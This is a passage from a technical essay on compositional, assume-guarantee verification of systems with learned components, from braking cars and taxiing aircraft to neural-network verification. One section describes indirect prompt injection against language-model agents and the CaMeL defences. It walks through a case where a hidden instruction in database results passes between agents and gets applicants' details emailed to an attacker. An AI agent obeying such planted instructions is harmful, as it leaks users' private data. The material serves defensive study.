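For properties like these, we can break the circularity by restating the promises step by step. The estimate is accurate at step t if the gap has been sufficient at every step up to t, and the gap is sufficient at step t + 1 if the estimates have been accurate at every step up to t. The car starts 100 m away, so the gap is sufficient at step 0. The estimate is therefore accurate at step 0, the gap is sufficient at step 1, the estimate is accurate at step 1, and so on. Neither part can be the first to fail, because each can fail only after the other has. *Modular Control Plane Verification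 via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites a 1981 proof by induction over time by Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, and includes time explicitly in its own assumptions to verify the software that chooses routes in computer networks.

This argument works for what computer scientists call safety properties, which state that nothing bad has happened so far. A violation of such a property always occurs at a definite step. The argument fails for liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens.

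Two self-driving cars are at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each car's contract guarantees that it will eventually cross, assuming that the other eventually crosses. If both wait forever, both contracts hold, because each car's assumption is false. Induction over time cannot rule out this deadlock, because it relies on finding a first failure, and at every moment either car might still cross later.

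The solution is an ordering that prevents the obligations from depending on each other in an endless circle. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) reviews several. Pnueli proved liveness by induction over an ordering that cannot descend for ever. Eugene Stark's rule covers sets of liveness properties without circular dependencies. Kenneth McMillan's rule allows a circle but requires some of its links to take time. *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs finish, gives each obligation a layer. A thread that holds one obligation may rely on another thread to fulfil a second obligation only if the second has a lower layer. For the two cars, each crossing would need a lower layer than the other, which is impossible, so the faulty proof cannot be written. If the designers give one car priority, its promise no longer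 depends on the other car and the proof succeeds.

### Computing the assumption

These rules, circular or not, need assumptions and guarantees that match. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, objects that people design true components in ignorance of each other, so it takes "prescience (or good fortune)" for each to assume just what the other guarantees. He describes Natarajan Shankar's alternative, in which designers prove a component correct in an idealised environment and later show that the real neighbouring component refines that environment. Designers still have to devise the idealised environment. Another option is to compute what the finished component needs from its environment.

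If the component is a finite-state machine, a learning algorithm called L* can do this. Dana Angluin published it in 1987 as a way to learn an unknown automaton, a machine that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. L* queries whether the automaton accepts particular sequences, and occasionally proposes a complete automaton. If the proposal is wrong, L* receives a sequence that shows the error. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that the unknown automaton accepts after one but not the other.

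Jamieson Cobleigh and colleagues adapted L* to compute assumptions, using a model checker (a program that searches all the states of a finite system) to answer the algorithm's queries. For example, M₁ could be a memory slot that holds one camera picture, and M₂ the scheduler that orders the events "write" and "read". The property P is that a new picture never overwrites an unread one.

1. The learner asks about the shortest sequences. A single write is harmless and so is a single read, so its first proposal for A allows everything.
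2. The model checker tests ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and finds the sequence "write, write", which destroys a picture.
3. The learner now has evidence that a write is harmless at the start and harmful straight after another write. It therefore separates the states "empty" and "full", adds a state for sequences that have already gone wrong, and proposes that two writes must always have a read between them.
4. This A passes the first check, so the model checker tests ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩. If the scheduler always orders a read between writes, both premises of the basic rule hold and the proof is finished.
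5. Otherwise the model checker finds a sequence from the scheduler that breaks A, and replays it on the slot. If the slot loses a picture, the joined system has a real fault. If it does not, A was too strict, and the learner uses the sequence to correct it.

The proposal in step 3 is the weakest possible assumption, because it allows every sequence that is safe for the slot. For finite-state components the procedure always ends, since each proposal has more states than the one before and none has more states than the weakest assumption. It can end before reaching the weakest assumption, with a stricter one that the actual neighbour meets.

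Rushby shows how to find assumptions from a sketch of a component, which may be all that exists early in a project. His example has two identical controllers that receive the same sensor reading through a distributor. A checker compares their outputs and signals a fault if they differ. He used a model checker to find a case in which the pair gives a wrong output but the checker signals no fault, added an assumption to exclude that case, and repeated the search until no cases remained.

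This required four assumptions. Two exclude coincidences that need two simultaneous faults. Another excludes healthy controllers that receive different inputs but produce the same output, and a redesign that also sends the inputs to the checker makes this assumption unnecessary. The last is that when both controllers receive the same reading, the reading is correct. Comparing the controllers cannot reveal when this assumption fails, so it deserves the most attention. Each assumption is the negation of a hazard, so a search like this one also lists the ways the design can fail.

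### What current tools automate

The composition formula, applied literally, produces long expressions full of internal variables. A carmaker wants a contract about roads and distances, not about a signal between two chips. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that computes contracts using only the inputs and outputs of the combined system.

In one Pacti example, a buffer with input i and output o assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. Its output feeds a second buffer, which assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. Pacti returns a contract for the combined system that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. This replaces the limit on the hidden signal o with a limit on the input i, which a user can satisfy. In general, Pacti may return an assumption that is stricter than necessary or a guarantee that is weaker than possible, but it does not return an assumption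 that is too weak or a guarantee that is too strong.

Pacti also computes the contract of a missing part, an operation called the quotient. Suppose the whole system should guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1 when i ≤ 1, and an existing part guarantees o ≤ 2i when i ≤ 2. The missing part receives o and produces o′. Since i is at most 1, o is at most 2, and Pacti computes that the missing part may assume o ≤ 2 and must guarantee o′ ≤ o + 1. The exact quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part that ensures the system meets its own contract. Incer and colleagues use the quotient to compute how reliably a car's object detector must recognise pedestrians. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) also treats delegation in agentic systems as a quotient, so the delegate's contract is whatever the existing parts leave undone.

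The 2023 version of Pacti works with linear inequalities. It can handle the braking example when the speed is fixed at 20 m/s, but not when the speed varies, because the term v²/12 is not linear. Vin and colleagues' tool uses Pacti for many of its combinations, but they had to prove the last step to their car's top-level requirement by hand, in a theory of arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general. Pacti also rejects a pair of components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs.

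*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to properties that unfold over time. GR(1), or "generalised reactivity (1)", is a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract can state what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what happens infinitely often. This covers a useful range of safety and liveness properties, and the restriction makes the computation manageable.

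Their main example is also emergency braking. A supervisor sets the mode and the commanded speed, and the vehicle follows that speed to within 0.5 m/s. Composing the two contracts in Pacti produces a condition found in neither of them, that the obstacle must be at least 20 m away whenever the traffic signal reads "clear". This condition arises because the supervisor may command a speed as low as a tenth of the distance in clear conditions, such as 1.6 m/s at 16 m, while the vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 m/s whenever the car is in its moving mode. Each contract looks reasonable alone, and I doubt many reviewers would notice the mismatch by reading them. Pacti took about a second in total to compute this composite, extend it with a third component that predicts the remaining distance, and derive a contract for a missing supervisor.

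The results are safe to use but often inexact. Narter and colleagues compared them with exact answers on thousands of small random problems and found no unsound result. On the nontrivial problems, the computed conditions on the surroundings were exact in 35% of cases and the computed guarantees in 79%. An inexact condition may reject surroundings in which the system would work. The results are inexact partly because the exact answer to a GR(1) problem sometimes cannot be written in GR(1).

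Other work automates the proof that a component satisfies its contract. The standard method for safety properties is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start, remains true after every possible step, and implies the property. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, use the example of a protocol in which several databases must all commit a transaction or all abort it. The requirement that no database commits while another aborts is not inductive by itself. If one database has committed and another is still working, the requirement holds, but the second may abort at the next step and break it. The protocol never reaches such a state, because no database commits until all are prepared, so the invariant has to include that fact.

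For large systems these extra facts become numerous, because the invariant has to stay true after every step of every component. Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and search for a local invariant that only has to stay true after that component's own steps. The local invariants joined by "and" form an invariant for the whole system. They used this method, partly by hand, to find an invariant for an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. They describe the protocol as too difficult for all existing automatic methods.

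### Where to divide a system

The tools start from components that somebody has already chosen, and their success depends largely on that choice. Narter and colleagues found that, on a family of problems with true-or-false variables, computing a condition took 0.06 seconds when two internal variables had to be removed, 27 seconds for six, and more than ten minutes for eight. A division that leaves many signals running between the parts can therefore add more computation than it saves. The list of signals can also be incomplete, and a contract cannot rule out an interaction through a variable missing from that list.

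An assumption about a component may also need to describe it in too much detail. The completeness proof in *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* shows that a suitable assumption always exists by using M₂ itself as the assumption. This is valid, since M₂ behaves like itself, but the first premise then requires checking M₁ together with all of M₂, which is the large check the rule was supposed to avoid. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a small assumption.

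Sometimes no small assumption is enough. If one component encrypts messages and another decrypts them, the decrypter works only if its input comes from the matching encryption, so its assumption has to describe the whole cipher. An engineer would treat the pair as one component, with the short specification that messages come out as they went in.

End-to-end training can create the same problem unintentionally. In the car whose camera and control networks were trained together, the control network depends on whatever signal the camera network happens to send. The boundary between the networks and the signal that crosses it are both well defined, but the only assumption about the signal that anyone knows to be sufficient may be that it comes from that exact camera network.

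## Obtaining or enforcing a contract for a learned part

The argument for the braking car relied on one fact about the perception system, that its estimate is within 2 m of the true distance, but did not show how to establish it. Engineers who write a component by hand can start from such a bound and design the code to meet it. They cannot do this for a camera network, which they train on examples because its task has no definition in terms of pixels.

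Checking a network on every possible picture is impossible. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, use this count to explain why verifying such a system as a whole is infeasible. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. A model checker can prove a contract for the rest of the car, which is that the car stops within three seconds if the network outputs "red". The requirement follows only if the network also outputs "red" whenever the light is red.

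For this missing half, they suggest proving that the network gives the same label to every picture close enough to a known example, which requires verification inside the network. A run-time guard would take a fail-safe action whenever a picture is not close to any known example. They had tried the proofs on handwritten digits and on a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, both far simpler than street scenes.

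### Working backwards from the rest of the system

The rest of the system can supply a specification for the network even though the pictures can't. At 20 m/s, the braking car needs 43.3 m to stop. Once a single estimate is 45.3 m or less, its controller brakes until the car stops. So the car is safe if at least one such estimate arrives before the gap shrinks to 43.3 m, however wrong the other estimates are. This is the weakest condition on the estimates that prevents a collision, and it is much less strict than requiring accuracy within 2 m at all times. A network that always outputs 10 m also meets it, because the car never starts moving.

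Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute such conditions automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, for an aeroplane that uses a camera to taxi. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a picture of the taxiway and outputs the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a controller uses both to steer. The plane must stay within 8 m of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

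The simplest version of the model has three positions (left, centre, right), three headings (pointing left, straight, pointing right) and three commands (turn left, go straight, turn right). The computation has five steps:

1. Join the models of the controller and the plane's motion, add an error state for breaking either requirement, and let the network's estimates take any value at any time.
2. Hide every signal except those that matter at the boundary with the network.
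3. Group the states that the system could be in after the same visible signals. If a group includes the error state, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Put no restriction on sequences of signals that the rest of the system never produces.
5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The machine that remains accepts exactly the sequences that keep the plane safe.

This computation does not use the network, so the result applies to any network. The table gives the conditions for the centre and left of the taxiway, and those for the right mirror them.

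| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All three | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight, right | 6 |
| Left, straight | Straight, right | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 3 |

When the plane is on the centre line, a bad estimate does no immediate harm because the next one can correct it. If the plane is left of the line and pointing left, it has to turn right. The controller gives that command for three estimates: the correct one, "left, straight" and "centre, pointing left". The network can therefore get the position or the heading wrong, as long as the mistake does not change the command. Testers can check these conditions on single labelled pictures. The test is more lenient than requiring every estimate to be correct, but Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that always passed it would keep the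 plane safe.

The method still works with finer divisions. With three positions, the controller and the plane's motion have 99 joint states, and the computed condition has 7 states. With 101 positions, the network has 303 possible outputs and there are 92,709 joint states. The computation then takes 82 seconds and produces a condition with 301 states.

These conditions depend on the plane's true position, which is not available while it is taxiing. The same method also produces a stricter condition on the estimates alone, which can serve as a run-time monitor. In the model, the plane starts on the centre line, each estimate leads to a fixed command, and each command moves the plane in a fixed way, so the past estimates determine where the plane is. The monitor in effect tracks the plane by dead reckoning and rejects any estimate that would steer it off the taxiway from its calculated position.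 The guarantee depends heavily on the model of the plane's motion, since a gust of wind that the model omits could put the plane somewhere else.

Păsăreanu and colleagues evaluated the monitor using error rates measured on 11,108 images. A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the monitored plane never broke either requirement in the model. The probability that the network would violate the condition at some point approached 1 as runs got longer for both versions of the network, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. The monitor interrupts runs that would otherwise be unsafe, so the plane's usefulness still depends on the network's accuracy.

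### Perception contracts

The weakest condition depends only on what the rest of the system can tolerate. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, also take into account what a particular network does. They first prove the system safe with perfect perception, using an invariant, such as a statement that keeps the vehicle inside its lane. A perception contract is then a set of pairs, each made up of a true state and an estimate of it, that satisfies two conditions:

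- Conformance: whenever the network estimates a true state, the resulting pair is in the contract.
- Correctness: if the system acts on any estimate that the contract allows, the invariant remains true.

The contract therefore has to allow every error that the network makes (conformance) and rule out every error that the system cannot tolerate (correctness). A logic engine can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the vehicle. Conformance concerns images, and no formal definition links images to true states, so Astorga and colleagues accept that they can only test it.

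One method builds the contract from a finite set of images with known true states. A learning program proposes a formula that covers all the network's errors on these images. A verification program then searches for a pair of true and estimated states that fits the formula but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program must exclude that pair from its next formula. In reported tests on a lane-keeping electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, the contracts generalised well to images from later runs.

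The permitted error usually varies with the situation. A vehicle in the middle of its lane and parallel to the road can tolerate a large error, while one at the edge can tolerate very little. A test drive can therefore reveal a problem even when nothing goes wrong, because an error that was harmless at low speed on a dry road still violates a contract that also covers high speeds and wet roads.

Li, Ji and colleagues extend perception contracts to cover stability as well as staying within limits. They use these contracts to find the range of environmental conditions, including lighting, in which a camera-guided aircraft reliably converges on its landing path.

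A contract can also correct a network's estimates while the vehicle is moving. The contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, so inverting it gives the possible true states for each estimate. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) have the controller act on the most dangerous of these states. If the camera reports 50 m and the true distance could be between 42 and 55 m, the car behaves as if the distance were 42 m.

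Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had broken its safety requirement. It kept the car safe in 33 of them, and drives in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to the ranges of possible states, which did not always include the true state. A second neural network trained on data produces those ranges, so the need to show conformance has shifted from the first network to the second.

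### Accuracy per image and safety per journey

Because real camera networks occasionally exceed any useful limit on error, a contract might instead state the percentage of frames they get right. Even a high percentage can allow errors on many journeys. Suppose a network is right on 99.9% of frames, and a short journey lasts 20 seconds at 30 frames per second, or 600 frames. If the errors are independent, the probability that every frame is right is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.55, so almost half of these journeys include at least one error.

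This does not mean that almost half of the journeys end in a crash. An isolated error lasts a thirtieth of a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 67 cm, and the next frame usually corrects it. But real errors tend to cluster, because the same fog or low sun affects one frame after another. At 99.9% accuracy, a journey has 0.6 wrong frames on average. If every failure lasted for 60 frames, only 1 journey in 100 would have one, but the car would then travel 40 m without usable perception. Accuracy per frame is the same in both cases, so it does not distinguish isolated errors from long, dangerous failures.

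TaxiNet's errors have a shared cause of this kind. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, by Watson, Alur and colleagues, reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the runs take place in each kind of light, the overall accuracy is about 73%. If errors were independent at that overall accuracy, ten wrong headings in a row would occur about once in 410,000 sets of ten images. With a separate error rate for each kind of light, they occur about once in 4,600 sets, or 90 times as often.

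Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model of perception for each condition. For each true state, they count how often the network gives each estimate. These frequencies form a probability kernel, which they combine with the controller and the vehicle's motion to get the probability of moving from any state to any other. They summarise a period in one condition by the probability of an error from each starting state and the probabilities of ending in each of the other states.

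Summaries of successive periods combine by a simple rule. If a bright stretch of taxiway has an error probability of 0.01, and a dark stretch has an error probability of 0.1 wherever the plane enters it, the total error probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the total when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Their model draws each estimate independently given the true state and the condition, so it doesn't account for causes of error that nobody has listed as conditions, such as a dirty lens.

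The measured frequencies are also uncertain, and the vehicle may go somewhere new. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address both problems:

1. They divide the possible states into small tiles, collect 100 or 200 estimates for each tile, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate.
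2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that is compatible with all the intervals.
3. For a new environment, they collect new data and calculate how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old intervals.

The resulting guarantee has one probability inside another, such as 95% confidence that the system succeeds at least 69% of the time. The 69% comes from a simulated task in which an agent with a noisy sensor has to reach a target without hitting a wall.

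Such bounds can be far below the system's real performance. In one comparison, the method guaranteed a success rate of 58%, while the agent succeeded in every recorded run. In another, halving the width of the tiles raised the guarantee from 4% to 99.98% for the same system. A low bound may therefore reflect a coarse analysis rather than a dangerous system.

The check for new environments worked well on large changes. When Peper and colleagues biased the sensor enough to cut the success rate to about half or less, confidence that the old model still applied fell from 65–78% to zero. They left smaller changes out of this comparison because they could not clearly classify them. This confidence is also a median over the tiles, so the model could fit badly in almost half of them, and a bad fit in just one can cause a crash.

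Their second task used a vision network to drive a simulated car up a hill. The guarantee was 99.9%, but the car started close to the goal at or near top speed. They name scalability as the main limitation, since even this small problem produced a model with about 23,000 transitions.

### Overriding the learned part

All these estimates depend on the collected images. Engineers can avoid this dependence by letting a simple, verified component override the learned one. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller stands by. A switch transfers control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

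Suppose a neural network controls the braking car's accelerator and brakes, and the simple controller only brakes fully until the car stops. The switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the network can accelerate the car by at most 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car could therefore travel 2 m before the next check and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 44.5 m to stop. With another 2 m for the error in the distance estimate, the switch has to hand control to the simple controller at 48.5 m. If it does, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle on a dry road even if the network's commands are random, so the manufacturer can retrain the network without repeating this calculation.

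A shield intervenes in individual actions instead of handing over control. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in the 2010s, and researchers have used them to restrict programs that learn by trial and error. To compute a shield, a program starts with all the states that are not errors. It removes any state in which every action could lead to an error or to a state already removed, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the remaining states.

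For the taxiing plane, the "safe commands" column of the table is a shield. If the controller tries to go straight when the plane is on the left and pointing left, the shield changes the command to a right turn. If the plane were too slow to recover from that position, the program would remove that state, and the shield would no longer let the plane go straight from the centre while pointing left, because doing so leads to the removed state. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that their monitor checks the network's estimates instead of the controller's actions, so it can catch an error earlier.

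A shield has to determine which row of the table applies, and the Simplex switch needs the distance to the obstacle. If both get this information from the camera network, they also miss any obstacle that the network misses. Overriding therefore works much better for a learned controller than for learned perception. For perception, the safeguard needs another source, such as radar, with its own contract and preferably different causes of failure.

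The safeguard also needs a safe action that is available in every state it allows. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback controller that can keep flying and land. Finally, the safeguard must be able to check the property before it is too late to act. A program can compare a distance with a threshold almost instantly, but no program can check whether a piece of medical advice is correct before a chatbot sends it.

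### Confining a language model

Some properties of language-model agents are much easier to check than the truth of what they write. These agents read emails and web pages and call tools, such as a program that sends messages. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page may follow them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Training a model to resist it helps but does not guarantee that the model will.

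CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what the hidden instructions can affect. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result.
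2. A quarantined model, which cannot call any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a tool call to a program that the privileged model wrote without seeing the instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. The policy can add restrictions on the data, for example by blocking an email that contains private information the recipient has no right to read.

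None of this depends on how the models work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the system as treating the language model as a black box, and contrasts it with a sandbox that only controls access to tools. If such a sandbox permits email, it also permits emailing stolen data, whereas CaMeL checks where each message's contents came from.

CaMeL meets the needs of a safeguard unusually well. Its interpreter creates the records that it checks, a lookup is fast, and refusing a tool call is usually a safe fallback. The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.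 Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a program before it sees any data, whereas an unprotected agent can read a result and then call another tool if it needs one.

The same experiments revealed a problem with combining protected agents. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. A database agent fetched the details, which included a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator put the text it received into its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as if it came from its user, and wrote a program that sent the details to both Julie and the attacker.

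Each agent had control-flow integrity, but the system did not. Expressed as a contract, each agent's guarantee is that its tool calls follow a trusted plan, on the assumption that its instructions are trustworthy. The coordinator did not guarantee that the instructions it passed on were trustworthy, so the notification agent's assumption was false. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove more generally that if a system has at least two agents in a hierarchy and a tool that returns untrusted data, and users can make certain ordinary kinds of request, then some request will break the system's control-flow integrity.

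The repair, multi-CaMeL, uses two separate channels so that the coordinator guarantees what the next agent assumes. One channel carries instructions from the coordinator, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models | Further loss of completed maintenance tasks |
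|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

The attack figures come from a separate benchmark with 949 attacked tasks per model. All the attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. Without protection, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark cannot show that GPT-5.5 needs CaMeL. But its attacks were fixed in advance, and participants in a large public competition in 2026 found successful attacks on every frontier model evaluated. The argument for enforcement is that it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

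That argument requires the interpreter's records to be right, just as the Simplex switch requires the right distance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that they can be wrong. Suppose an agent runs these lines on an untrusted document:

```
send_copy = True
if "confidential" in document:
    send_copy = False
```

If the word does not appear, the last line never runs. The interpreter may then still record `send_copy` as trusted, although its value depends on the document and an attacker can control it by leaving the word out. Multi-CaMeL's current implementation has the same fault, so its proof holds for the design but not fully for the code. *The LLMbda Calculus* provides a small programming language for agents, with a formally verified interpreter. An agent written in this language handled banking tasks from a standard benchmark with a subset of CaMeL's policies.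 Some kinds of task required weaker defences, which the programmer must state explicitly.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they provide no natural way to state a liveness property of a whole run, such as "the agent eventually answers every customer."

An agent can also follow a trusted plan and still give the wrong answer. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the machine or dates the user asked for, and returned data for similar ones. The coordinator's program, written before the data arrived, used this data without detecting the mismatch.

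## Dividing one trained neural network into parts

CaMeL's interpreter and the Simplex switch work regardless of what happens inside the learned component. To prove something about the component itself, a verifier has to reason about its weights, and this computation soon becomes infeasible for a large network. A network is a chain of layers whose functions determine the function of the whole, so an obvious remedy is to divide the network into pieces and prove a contract for each one.

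Most such proofs are about local robustness, which means that the label of a known picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than some small amount. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to prove this property for their traffic-light network.

Verification is difficult because a typical unit replaces negative results with zero, which gives it two modes, on and off. An exact proof may have to consider every combination of modes, and 300 units have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Verifiers therefore start with bounds and divide the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

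### From one block to the next

Suppose we cut a network into a first block N₁ and a second block N₂. The assume-guarantee rule then needs only the premises ⟨A⟩ N₁ ⟨I⟩ and ⟨I⟩ N₂ ⟨G⟩, where A is a condition on the network's input, I on the values passed from N₁ to N₂, and G on the output. Values only move forwards through the network, so the blocks cannot each depend on the other's guarantee, as components in a closed loop can. The only condition left to choose is I, which N₁ must guarantee and N₂ assumes.

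The simplest choice is a range for each number that crosses the cut. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2p − q + 1) and p and q each lie between 0 and 1, its output ranges from 0 to 3, with the maximum at p = 1 and q = 0. Repeating this for every unit gives the ranges that the next layer may assume. If the ranges at the end of the network satisfy G, the proof is finished. If they don't, the network may still have the property, because the ranges can include combinations of values that the network never produces. The verifier then has to look for narrower ranges.

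### A correct bound that proves nothing

If each of a network's ten layers at most doubles a disturbance to its input, a disturbance of size 1 to the network's input changes its output by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This bound holds for every such network, including those that hardly amplify the disturbance.

Here is one that doesn't amplify it. Each layer takes two numbers, p and q, and outputs two more. To keep the arithmetic short, the layers leave negative numbers as they are.

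- u = 1.25p + 0.75q
- v = −0.75p − 1.25q

If p and q lie between −1 and 1, then u and v lie between −2 and 2. If these ranges are all we know about u and v, the next layer's outputs could be anywhere between −4 and 4. Repeating this calculation for each layer gives a range of −1,024 to 1,024 for the tenth. But every second layer undoes the one before it, since 1.25u + 0.75v = p and −0.75u − 1.25v = q, so the tenth layer's outputs are the original p and q, which lie between −1 and 1.

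The loss occurs at the boundary between layers. The second layer could output 4 only if u and v were both 2. But u is 2 only when p and q are both 1, and v is then −2, so the second layer outputs 1. The ranges give the limits of u and v separately, but not how they vary together. This network would easily meet a requirement that its final outputs stay below 5, but a proof based on ranges would already have failed at the third layer.

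A verifier that handles both layers at once can write the second layer's output in terms of p and q, and the terms in q cancel. Leading verifiers carry linear relations like this through many layers, with some slack for each unit that could be either on or off. Storing these relations for a deep network takes a lot of memory, so cutting the network into parts saves memory but loses precision.

The same exchange helps with unusual hardware that can represent only a limited number of variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) bounds each output of the early layers with a range, so that only the later layers have to fit on the machine.

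### CoVeNN

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that runs on top of an existing verifier and is designed to recover some of the lost precision. Where possible, it cuts the network late, at points where few numbers pass from one piece to the next, and into the largest pieces the verifier can handle.

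In the CoVeNN paper's small example, the network is cut once, and two numbers, here called a and b, cross the cut. CoVeNN needs ranges for a and b that are narrow enough for the second block's proof to succeed and wide enough to contain the first block's outputs.

| Source of the ranges | Range of a | Range of b | Proved for the first block? | Enough for the second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick bound from the verifier | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes | No |
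| Search for extreme outputs | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No | Not applicable |
| A compromise between them | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | No | Not applicable |
| The compromise, loosened | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes | Yes |

The search finds outputs that the first block can produce, so the true ranges are at least as wide as those in the second row. CoVeNN then chooses ranges between these and the quick bounds, and runs the verifier to try to prove them. If the verifier cannot prove that a is at least −3, it still returns a weaker bound, for example that a + 3 is at least −1, which proves that a is at least −4. A failed attempt therefore still produces a valid range, often narrower than the quick bound. CoVeNN repeats this for up to four rounds, concentrating on the numbers with the widest ranges.

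The experiments used seven networks for small colour pictures. Four were classifiers with 20 to 110 layers, and three were autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it. For each network, Duong and colleagues generated 20 properties. A classifier's label had to stay the same under small changes to a picture, and an autoencoder's reconstruction had to stay close to the original. Each check had a time limit of one hour on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the number of properties proved for each network with NeuralSAT, a leading tool, as the underlying verifier.

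| Network | Weights | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 20 layers | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Wider autoencoder, 20 layers | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, 28 layers | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 20 layers | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 38 layers | 230,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 56 layers | 348,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier, 110 layers | 706,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
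| Total, out of 140 | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

With αβ-CROWN, another leading verifier, the total rose from 11 to 59. Forty-two of the 140 problems were not settled by any tool in the study.

The nearly sevenfold gain depends on the choice of networks, because Duong and colleagues wanted problems too hard for existing verifiers. In a separate series of classifiers, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT proved the same number of properties for every network small enough for NeuralSAT to finish. NeuralSAT ran out of memory on every larger one. The main benefit of dividing the network is therefore that the problem fits in the card's memory, and a card with more memory would narrow the gap.

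CoVeNN also makes few cuts. It divided the 110-layer classifier into three pieces, so it discarded the relations between values at only two places. Refinement takes extra time because the verifier has to work on the earlier pieces again in each round. Duong and colleagues say the extra time is not excessive, but refinement ran until the time limit on 15 of the 20 problems for the deepest autoencoder.

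Each of these proofs covers only one picture and its close neighbours, so the 13 proofs for the largest classifier establish only that its label is stable around 13 pictures. The ranges at the cuts describe internal numbers that nobody has interpreted, so an engineer can check a whole proof without learning how the network recognises a horse.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Mechanistic interpretability examines a network's weights and internal values to try to work out what procedure the network has learned. Its explanations are hard to grade because a plausible one can leave out much of what the network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes grading an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

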